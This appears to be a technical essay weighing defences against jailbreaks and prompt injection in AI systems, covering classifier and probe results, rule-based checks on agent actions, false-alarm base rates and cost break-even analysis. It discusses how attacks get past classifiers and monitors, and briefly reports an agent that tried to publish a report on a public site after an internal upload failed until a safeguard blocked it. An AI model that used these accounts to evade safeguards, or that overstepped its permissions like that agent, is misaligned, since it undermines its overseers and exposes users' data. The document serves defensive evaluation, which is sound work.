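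A defence can also look effective because it confuses a weak model. In the *LLMail-Inject* contest, almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting when the assistant had ten emails to read. The organisers suspect the model could not process the complex formatting. If so, it may have been failing at the user's task too.

### Helpful-only models and Constitutional Classifiers

A helpful-only model can have the same knowledge and skill as the released version, so it suits tests of jailbreak filters. It is less suitable for testing defences against prompt injection, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from ignoring an instruction in someone else's email. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still ignore injected instructions.

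Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a helpful-only model to work out what each layer of defence contributed. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Participants in a bug-bounty programme tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the first version of the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then ran a random 10% of their prompts on four systems. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained at least half the detail of a typical helpful-only answer.

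| System | Success rate per prompt |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training lowered the success rate by only about an eighth, and the two classifiers then stopped about 96% of the attacks that still succeeded. The helpful-only model was a reasonable stand-in for the released model, which resisted few of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. The success rate on the helpful-only model was low, probably because participants reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, which could leave the forbidden details out of the reply. This version of the classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so a usable product would need different settings.

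Sharma and colleagues then tested improved classifiers on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using automated attacks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. The 86% is high because the researchers had discarded every attack that failed on a helpful-only model, so it is not the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks. Safety training alone stopped about 14% of the remaining attacks. Dividing 5% by 86% shows that the classifiers missed at most about 6% of the attacks that beat safety training alone.

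*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the next generation of classifiers but does not give the unguarded models' rates. It compared four classifier systems, guarding three models, by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

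| Classifier system | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

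The last system's rate is about a quarter of the first's. But if the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the last system's favour would still occur about 15% of the time. The guarded model also changed, and the paper gives no attack success rate for any of these models without classifiers, so the fall could partly reflect better safety training.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model makes little difference, because the 2025 results showed that most of the protection came from the classifiers. That inference is fair for models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a developer would need to check it again for each more resistant model. Replaying the same prompts on the guarded model with the classifiers off would be enough.

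### Models that always obey, and no model at all

A tester can train a model to follow every instruction it reads, wherever the instruction appears. This model won't resist attacks, so the attack success rate without the defence depends only on whether the model can carry out the attacker's request. The training also changes the model's internal activity, so a probe that reads that activity may perform differently than it would on the original model.

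Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the extreme case with a program that always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack in their library in every available form. They also tested four rule-based defences without a model, by feeding them 33 working variants of the attacker's actions. The table compares these results with those for the two real models, which faced only static attacks.

| Rule on actions | Variants admitted, no model | 1.5B model | 7B model | Simulated obedient model |
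|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 of 33 | 42% | 67% | 92% |
| Simple checks on each action's details | 18 of 33 | 10% | 21% | 92% |
| Stricter checks on the details | 6 of 33 | 9% | 22% | 62% |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 of 33 | 1% | 8% | 23% |

On the real models, the simple and stricter checks looked equally good. Nothing prompted these models to write the same action in other ways, so the tests on them did not reveal the simple checks' weakness. The two artificial tests did, so removing the model made testing more informative here, even though the baseline was far from zero.

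The last column also gives an upper limit for real models. These rules don't use the model to make decisions, so on the same 13 tasks and attacks, no real model could do worse than one that always obeys. Permissions tied to the user's task failed in three of the 13 tasks, and none of the failures was severe. One was a false statement in a report the user had requested. A developer can use a limit like this without knowing anything about residual attacks, though it doesn't cover attacks outside the library.

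For a system prompt, the simulation was uninformative. The simulated model obeyed the attacker by definition, so every attack succeeded whatever the prompt contained.

### Why system prompts and probes are hard to carry over

A system prompt works by changing what the model does, so its effect can't be separated from the model's own behaviour. A weak model may be easy to attack and also bad at following the instruction meant to protect it.

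The study by Aljumaily and colleagues shows both effects. In a first test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model summarised documents containing a harmless injected command. It followed the command in 20 of 144 runs without a protective prompt and in 18 of 144 with one. This difference is not statistically detectable, but the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for the prompt's effect runs from a nine-point reduction in the attack's success rate to a six-point increase. A test would need about 300 runs with the prompt and 300 without it to detect a halving of that rate.

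A later test used the full set of tasks, with 156 attacks for each model and defence, and gave clearer results. The percentages are the share of attacks in which the model proposed the attacker's action.

| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 86% |
| Protective prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Protective prompt and spotlighting | 47% | 42% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 0% |

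The prompt had no measurable effect on the smaller model but cut the larger one's failures by about a third. Testing only on the weaker model would have led a developer to underrate the defence. The detector also did better on the larger model, but the detector was the agent's own model with a different prompt, so changing the agent changed the detector too. With only 13 tasks, the percentages are uncertain, though a gap as wide as 31 points versus two is unlikely to be chance.

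A prompt's effect still varies among stronger models. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) tested a safety reminder against ordinary-looking tasks that push a model towards producing harmful content. In a chat setting, the reminder lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate to 23%, while other leading models still failed 79% to 93% of the time. When Sonnet 4.5 worked as an agent, it failed 92% of the time with the same reminder. A result for a system prompt therefore applies only to the model and kind of product tested.

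Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, report another apparent difference between models. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering cut jailbreak success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but success on Mistral-7B rose from 50% to 60%. With 20 prompts per model, the rise on Mistral-7B is two extra successes, which could easily be chance.

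The fall in attack success on Llama looks more reliable, but the scoring program failed to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes. In the paper's main test, it counted at least 49 of the model's refusals as successful attacks for this reason. The same error may have inflated the undefended success rate of 45%, which would make paraphrasing look more effective than it was.

Probes have a similar problem because they read a model's internal activity. A developer who switches to a weakened model has to retrain the probe, and then tests a different probe from the one in the product. Probes are still a useful second layer, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

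### The same filters on a weaker and a stronger model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards on two open models from 2023. They chose Vicuna-7B as their main target because it was weak. On a more resistant model, they said, several safeguards would almost never fail and the statistics would be undefined. Their strongest attack succeeded 74% of the time on Vicuna and about 15% of the time on the second model, Llama-2-7b-chat. The table shows the share of 100 attack prompts that each of four safeguards blocked. Optimised prompts are fluent texts that a search program improved against the model, and plain prompts are undisguised harmful requests.

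| Safeguard | Optimised, Vicuna | Optimised, Llama-2 | Plain, Vicuna | Plain, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, a separate classifier | 96% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0% | 49% | 89% | 94% |
| Probe on an early layer | 0% | 0% | 21% | 44% |

The guard model and the text filter inspect only the prompt, so they gave identical results on both models. The probes, which the researchers had retrained for Llama-2, gave different results. The middle-layer probe blocked about half of the optimised prompts on Llama-2, but a tester who tried it only on Vicuna would have concluded that it was useless against them.

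The guard model's identical scores are limited evidence that it catches the attacks that work, because they cover all 100 prompts and most of the optimised ones failed against Llama-2 anyway. A guard model that blocked 96 prompts could have missed four of the roughly 15 that worked, and so caught only about 73% of the successful attacks. In this case, the full set of seven safeguards let nothing through on Llama-2, so no such gap appeared.

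Another safeguard queries the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. It lowered attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 65%, but the researchers found no reduction on Llama-2 when they ran the same prompts with and without it. This is only weak evidence that the safeguard stops working on stronger models, because the same relative reduction from a baseline of 15% would be less than two points, too small for a test of this size to detect.

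Neither of these models has a baseline close to the near-zero ones of 2026. The closest evidence for current models comes from Anthropic's coding test against the stronger attacker, in which probes stopped 80% of the otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 19% on the more resistant Sonnet 5.

### What carries over to the strong model

Testing on a weakened model can show whether a defence works at all. If a defence stops nothing when most attacks succeed, it is unlikely to be worth adding to a model that resists them, unless it is a system prompt or probe that couldn't work properly on the weaker model.

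Of the findings from a weakened model, the kinds of attack a defence misses carry over best, because a stronger model does not make them easier for an input filter to detect. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a string of optimised gibberish and none of the fluent ones, on both Vicuna and Llama-2. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, four input defences let every harmful task through because the requests looked like normal work, while a classifier applied to the replies flagged about 94% of them as unsafe.

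Rankings carry over when the gaps are wide and the attacks are similar. On attacks that triggered the tool in the two phases of the *LLMail-Inject* contest, the detectors had these catch rates:

| Detector | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60% | 43% |
| TaskTracker, a probe on Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Language model asked to judge each email | 99.4% | 96.5% |

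The text classifier came last both times, but the other two swapped places once participants faced stronger defences. The kind of attacker can matter even more. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model cut attack success on Vicuna to 3% against the optimised prompts. When a language model wrote and revised the attacks instead, 19% of them succeeded, although that attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

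Tests on a weakened model can't show how often the defence would catch the attacks that still beat the strong model, so they can't show how many successes it would prevent on the strong model. If the defence is a filter that reads only text or actions, the tester can measure this catch rate more directly by collecting attacks that beat the strong model, however long that takes, and running only those through the filter.

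A small collection of residual attacks can be enough to refute a claim about a filter. If a filter caught 95% of residual attacks, the chance of it missing six out of ten would be less than three in a million. To support a catch rate of at least 95%, however, the tester would need 59 independent residual attacks, and the filter would have to catch them all.

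## Is a defence worth its cost when few attacks are left to stop?

A filter that checks every input blocks the same share of harmless inputs however well the model behind it resists attacks. When the model is more resistant, the filter has fewer attacks left to stop, so it provides less benefit while still blocking as many harmless inputs. Whether it is still worth having depends on how often attacks arrive and how much harm a successful attack or a wrongly blocked input does.

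### The break-even condition

A layer pays for itself when

*a* × *b* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *a*) × *f* × *W*

The left side is the average harm prevented per input, where *a* is the share of inputs that carry an attack, *b* is the model's failure rate on those attacks without the layer, *c* is the layer's catch rate on residual attacks, and *H* is the harm from one successful attack. The right side is the cost of wrong blocks per input, where *f* is the false-positive rate and *W* is the cost of one wrong block. Computing and delay add to the right side.

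Suppose one input in 100,000 carries an attack and the model fails on 0.5% of attacks. The defence catches 70% of those failures and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless inputs.

| | Number per billion inputs |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 |
| Attacks that would succeed without the layer | 50 |
| Successful attacks that the layer stops | 35 |
| Harmless inputs that the layer blocks | about 1,000,000 |

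The defence layer makes about 28,600 wrong blocks for every attack it stops. The figure would be about 710 if the same layer protected an older model that failed on 20% of attacks.

The layer is therefore worth having only if a successful attack does more harm than 28,600 wrong blocks. That probably isn't true for an assistant that only summarises web pages, but it might be for an agent that can move money. The dollar amounts below are invented.

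| System | Harm per successful attack | Cost per wrong block | Harm prevented per billion inputs | Cost of wrong blocks per billion inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising assistant | $20 | $0.05 | $700 | $50,000 |
| Payment agent that retries after a block | $20,000 | $0.05 | $700,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment agent that asks a person after a block | $20,000 | $2 | $700,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The same agent, with checks on payments only | $20,000 | $2 | $700,000 | $2,000 |

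The last row assumes that one input in 1,000 leads to a payment, that every harmful attack must end in a payment, and that the layer's error rates stay the same. Under these assumptions, the layer makes only about 29 wrong blocks for each attack it stops. Checking only the few actions that can do serious harm can therefore matter more than making the check more accurate. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't run its action classifier on file reads or on edits to files inside the project.

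### False alarms when attacks are rare

Intrusion detection had this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network whose million log records a day covered 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so at most about 2% of its alarms would be real. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong.

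Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detection systems more than missed intrusions do, and the same is true in the worked example. Catching every attack would lower the number of wrong blocks per attack stopped only from 28,600 to 20,000, while cutting false positives tenfold would lower it to 2,860.

A resistant model makes the problem worse, because most real attacks would have failed without the defence. If the layer flags 70% of the 10,000 attacks, it raises about 140 false alarms for each attack it flags. Only 35 of those 7,000 flagged attacks would have succeeded.

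Published tests usually don't show how a detector performs when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also tested their own detector, which looks for signs of a hijack in the record of a finished session. It ranked a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But when they set the share of hijacked sessions at 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates and one hijack in 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 25,000 false alerts for every true one.

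### How realistic the example is

The attack share and failure rate in the example are close to those in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000 addresses. The study also had 13 models summarise pages containing a sample of the injections, and the closed commercial models among them followed the injections in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%.

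Neither number is a good estimate for a particular product. The search looked for known English phrases, so it missed disguised injections, and it left out email and most social media. Many of the injections it found were attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away from their content, so following one would not always do harm. Popular sites also had fewer injections. An attacker who wants money would more likely write directly to a company's payment agent, so attacks could make up a far larger share of what that agent reads than of the web at large.

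The false-positive rate depends on the users. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy but flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts. They deliberately chose difficult prompts, so this is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but it does suggest that people who work on security would face most of the wrong blocks.

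A catch rate of 70% with 0.1% false positives may be generous for a text filter. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors it tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. The test deliberately mixed several unfamiliar collections of attacks, so the detectors might do better elsewhere. If the best result carried over to residual attacks, the filter in the example would make 1.6 million wrong blocks for each attack it stopped.

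A filter's overall catch rate may not match its catch rate on attacks that work against the model, because the filter and the model can miss the same attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign of this for two production detectors. The attacks they missed succeeded against the target model 39% to 44% of the time, and those they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. For those detectors and that target, the overall catch rate was a fair guide to the catch rate on working attacks. But over a third of the attacks worked, so the result may not hold for a model that fails on only 0.5% of attacks.

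How much a wrong block disrupts an agent's work depends partly on the defence's design. Anthropic's action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The agent usually tries another way, so a wrong block leads to one retry. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person, and an unattended run ends. At 0.4%, a session of 5,000 actions would reach 20 wrong blocks on average, even if none of the actions were dangerous.

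### What happens to the text that a defence resists

A wrong block is visible to the user, but a model can also resist an injection by silently dropping text that the user needed. When a document contains a sentence that sounds like a command, the model should translate it if asked to translate the document, and keep it if asked to edit the document. A test that counts only successful attacks doesn't measure whether the model did so.

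*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model obeys an injected question, processes it as data or suppresses it. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML. They wrote 1,168 examples in which a model had to translate, edit, extract names from or count items in a text containing an inserted question. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document that names two, and the inserted question asks which state a third university is in. A model that answers with the state has obeyed the injection. A model that lists all three universities has correctly processed the question as data, and one that lists only two has suppressed it.

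Security in this study is the share of outputs that do not obey the inserted text, or 100% minus the attack success rate. Fidelity is the share that do not suppress the inserted text. The researchers tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings, and none scored high on both. The table shows five of these combinations, and its last column gives the share of outputs that processed the text as data.

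| System | Security | Fidelity | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |

SecAlign retrains the model, so strictly it changes the baseline, while DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the input. Both seem to make the models worse on the fidelity score, but that score is too high for the undefended models, because an output that obeys the injection has not suppressed it and so counts as faithful. The last column better measures how often the model did its job. By that measure, SecAlign improved both models, and DefensiveTokens made the smaller one worse.

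The researchers also checked how each defence performed on the 574 examples in which the undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the injection.

| Outcome on the 574 examples | SecAlign | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processed as data | 310 (54.0%) | 154 (26.8%) |
| Suppressed | 210 (36.6%) | 346 (60.3%) |
| Still obeyed | 7 (1.2%) | 17 (3.0%) |
| Other, such as a refusal | 47 (8.2%) | 57 (9.9%) |

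Both defences stopped at least 97% of these attacks, but SecAlign produced the correct result twice as often. That makes SecAlign much better for a translation service, but the two are nearly equally useful for an agent that only has to avoid sending money to a stranger.

This kind of measurement still works when no attacks succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never obeyed an injection in 252 further scenarios with agents, yet their fidelity scores were 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. Sonnet scored lowest, but it never dropped the text without saying that something was wrong, which makes its omissions easier for the user to correct. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model dropped the text without any such warning 122 times.

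All the examples contained an inserted question, many of them with wording typical of attacks, so the scores are not false-positive rates for ordinary text. The questions were also fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might change both scores. Training can reduce the trade-off. When the researchers trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing over suppression, the share of editing examples that it processed correctly rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and it still followed fewer than 1% of the injections.

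Hermon and colleagues also give a rule for a single suspicious passage. A system should drop it when the probability that it is an attack exceeds

*C*(drop) / (*C*(drop) + *C*(hijack))

where the two costs are those of losing harmless text and of a hijack. If lost text costs $1 and a hijack costs $1,000, the system should drop anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. Their formula treats every attack that gets through as a hijack. If the model obeys only 0.5% of attacks, the expected cost of letting one through is $5, and the threshold rises to about 17%. A filter tuned for an older model may therefore be far too strict for its successor.

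### Reasons to keep a layer without a measured benefit

People usually justify such a layer as insurance, in case someone discovers a new kind of attack or an update makes the model less resistant. Updates and changes of settings don't always make a model more resistant. Hermon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed slightly more injections with low reasoning effort than with none (17.6% against 14.8%), and that Llama 3.3 70B obeyed slightly more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

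The worked example gives a rough value for this insurance. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the model's failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 20% for one month before the developer repairs it. Averaged over many years, this lowers the number of wrong blocks per attack stopped only from 28,600 to about 24,600. But attackers would probably notice, and if the attack share also rose a hundredfold during that month, the figure would fall to about 1,600. The case for insurance depends mostly on there being a surge of attacks that work, and on the layer catching 70% of attacks that its developers have never seen.

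A layer can also protect against harm that involves no attacker. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Prevented mistakes belong on the left side of the break-even condition, and for some agents they may outweigh the prevented attacks.

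Alerts and records are useful even when the model would have resisted the attack, since they show who is attacking and how often, but they need checking. When Google scanned the web for known injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, and many were in research papers and articles about injection. Its researchers had a language model sort the matches and then checked the results by hand. A false positive does much less harm in a layer that only records than in one that blocks, so a recording layer can be worth running where a blocking layer isn't.

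Developers can usually update a filter faster than they can retrain a model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that defending against injection takes continuing work. Anthropic strengthened its action classifier as a result of work with Apollo Research that began as a two-week pilot.

Deterrence is the weakest of these arguments. Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits, so a layer that makes attacks harder might persuade some to give up. But a resistant model already defeats crude attacks, and leaving text on a web page takes almost no effort. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old archived copies of some pages with injections, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained injections, although few models obey them. Persistent attackers are no easier to deter. Willison considers a filter that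 catches 99% of attacks practically worthless against someone who will search for the remaining 1%.

### Reasons to remove it

A defence that seems to work can make people careless. Teams may give an agent more access or let it run longer because a filter is on, which exposes it to more attacks and increases the harm each could do. The value of a defence also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

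A short delay on each request adds up to a long wait for each attack stopped. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured an average delay of 0.97 seconds per request with GPT-4o as the filter. In the worked example, the layer checks about 28.6 million inputs for each attack it stops, so users would wait a combined ten months at that speed. Newer and smaller filters may be much faster. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) recommends cheap filters for routine use and a slower reasoning model only where accuracy matters more than cost.

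Each layer of defence also adds another way for the system to fail. Anthropic's misuse classifier sent requests to an older model that was easier to hijack. In a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop a malicious process.

### Which of these claims can be tested

A defence's false-positive rate is much easier to measure than the number of extra attacks it stops, because harmless inputs are plentiful. A developer can run the defence in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but blocks nothing, and have people check a sample of what it would have blocked. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the developer needs about 385,000 harmless inputs to estimate it to within a tenth of its value.

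A count of blocks is weak evidence that a defence is useful unless someone checks whether the blocked actions were dangerous. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But if 0.4% of harmless actions there were wrongly blocked, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if none of the actions were dangerous.

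Most of the other claims have a workable test too.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The layer stops unknown attacks | Freeze it, then try it on kinds of attack that first appeared later |
| It covers for a weaker model | Run the attacks on older versions and fallback models, with the layer on and off |
| Its alerts are useful | Plant harmless test attacks in live traffic and record how many the staff notice, and how soon |
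| Developers can update it quickly | Time the repair after a new attack, then test unseen variants and harmless inputs |
| It makes people careless | Switch it on for a random half of teams and compare the access they give their agents |
| It interrupts or delays work | Compare completed tasks and waiting time between the same two groups |
| It adds points of failure | Make it crash or time out on purpose and see whether the agent stops or carries on unprotected |

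A cheaper defence may work as well, so the comparison should include one with the same false-positive rate. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a simple input filter with and without an added review of the model's replies, at equal false-positive rates. The review brought little benefit on one set of prompts and no consistent benefit on another.

The benefit of a defence can be bounded even when it hasn't been measured. If a model resists all of 720 independent attacks, its failure rate on similar attacks is unlikely to exceed 0.415%. With the attack share and false-positive rate from the example, a defence that caught every remaining attack would still block at least 24,000 harmless inputs for each attack it stopped. If that is too many, the defence needs a justification other than stopping those attacks.

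The claim that a defence deters attackers is the hardest to test, because people who decide not to attack leave no record. For jailbreaks, a developer could tell a random half of blocked users that a filter had stopped them, give the rest an ordinary refusal, and count how many in each group try again. This test wouldn't work for prompt injections, because someone who hides one in a web page never sees either message.
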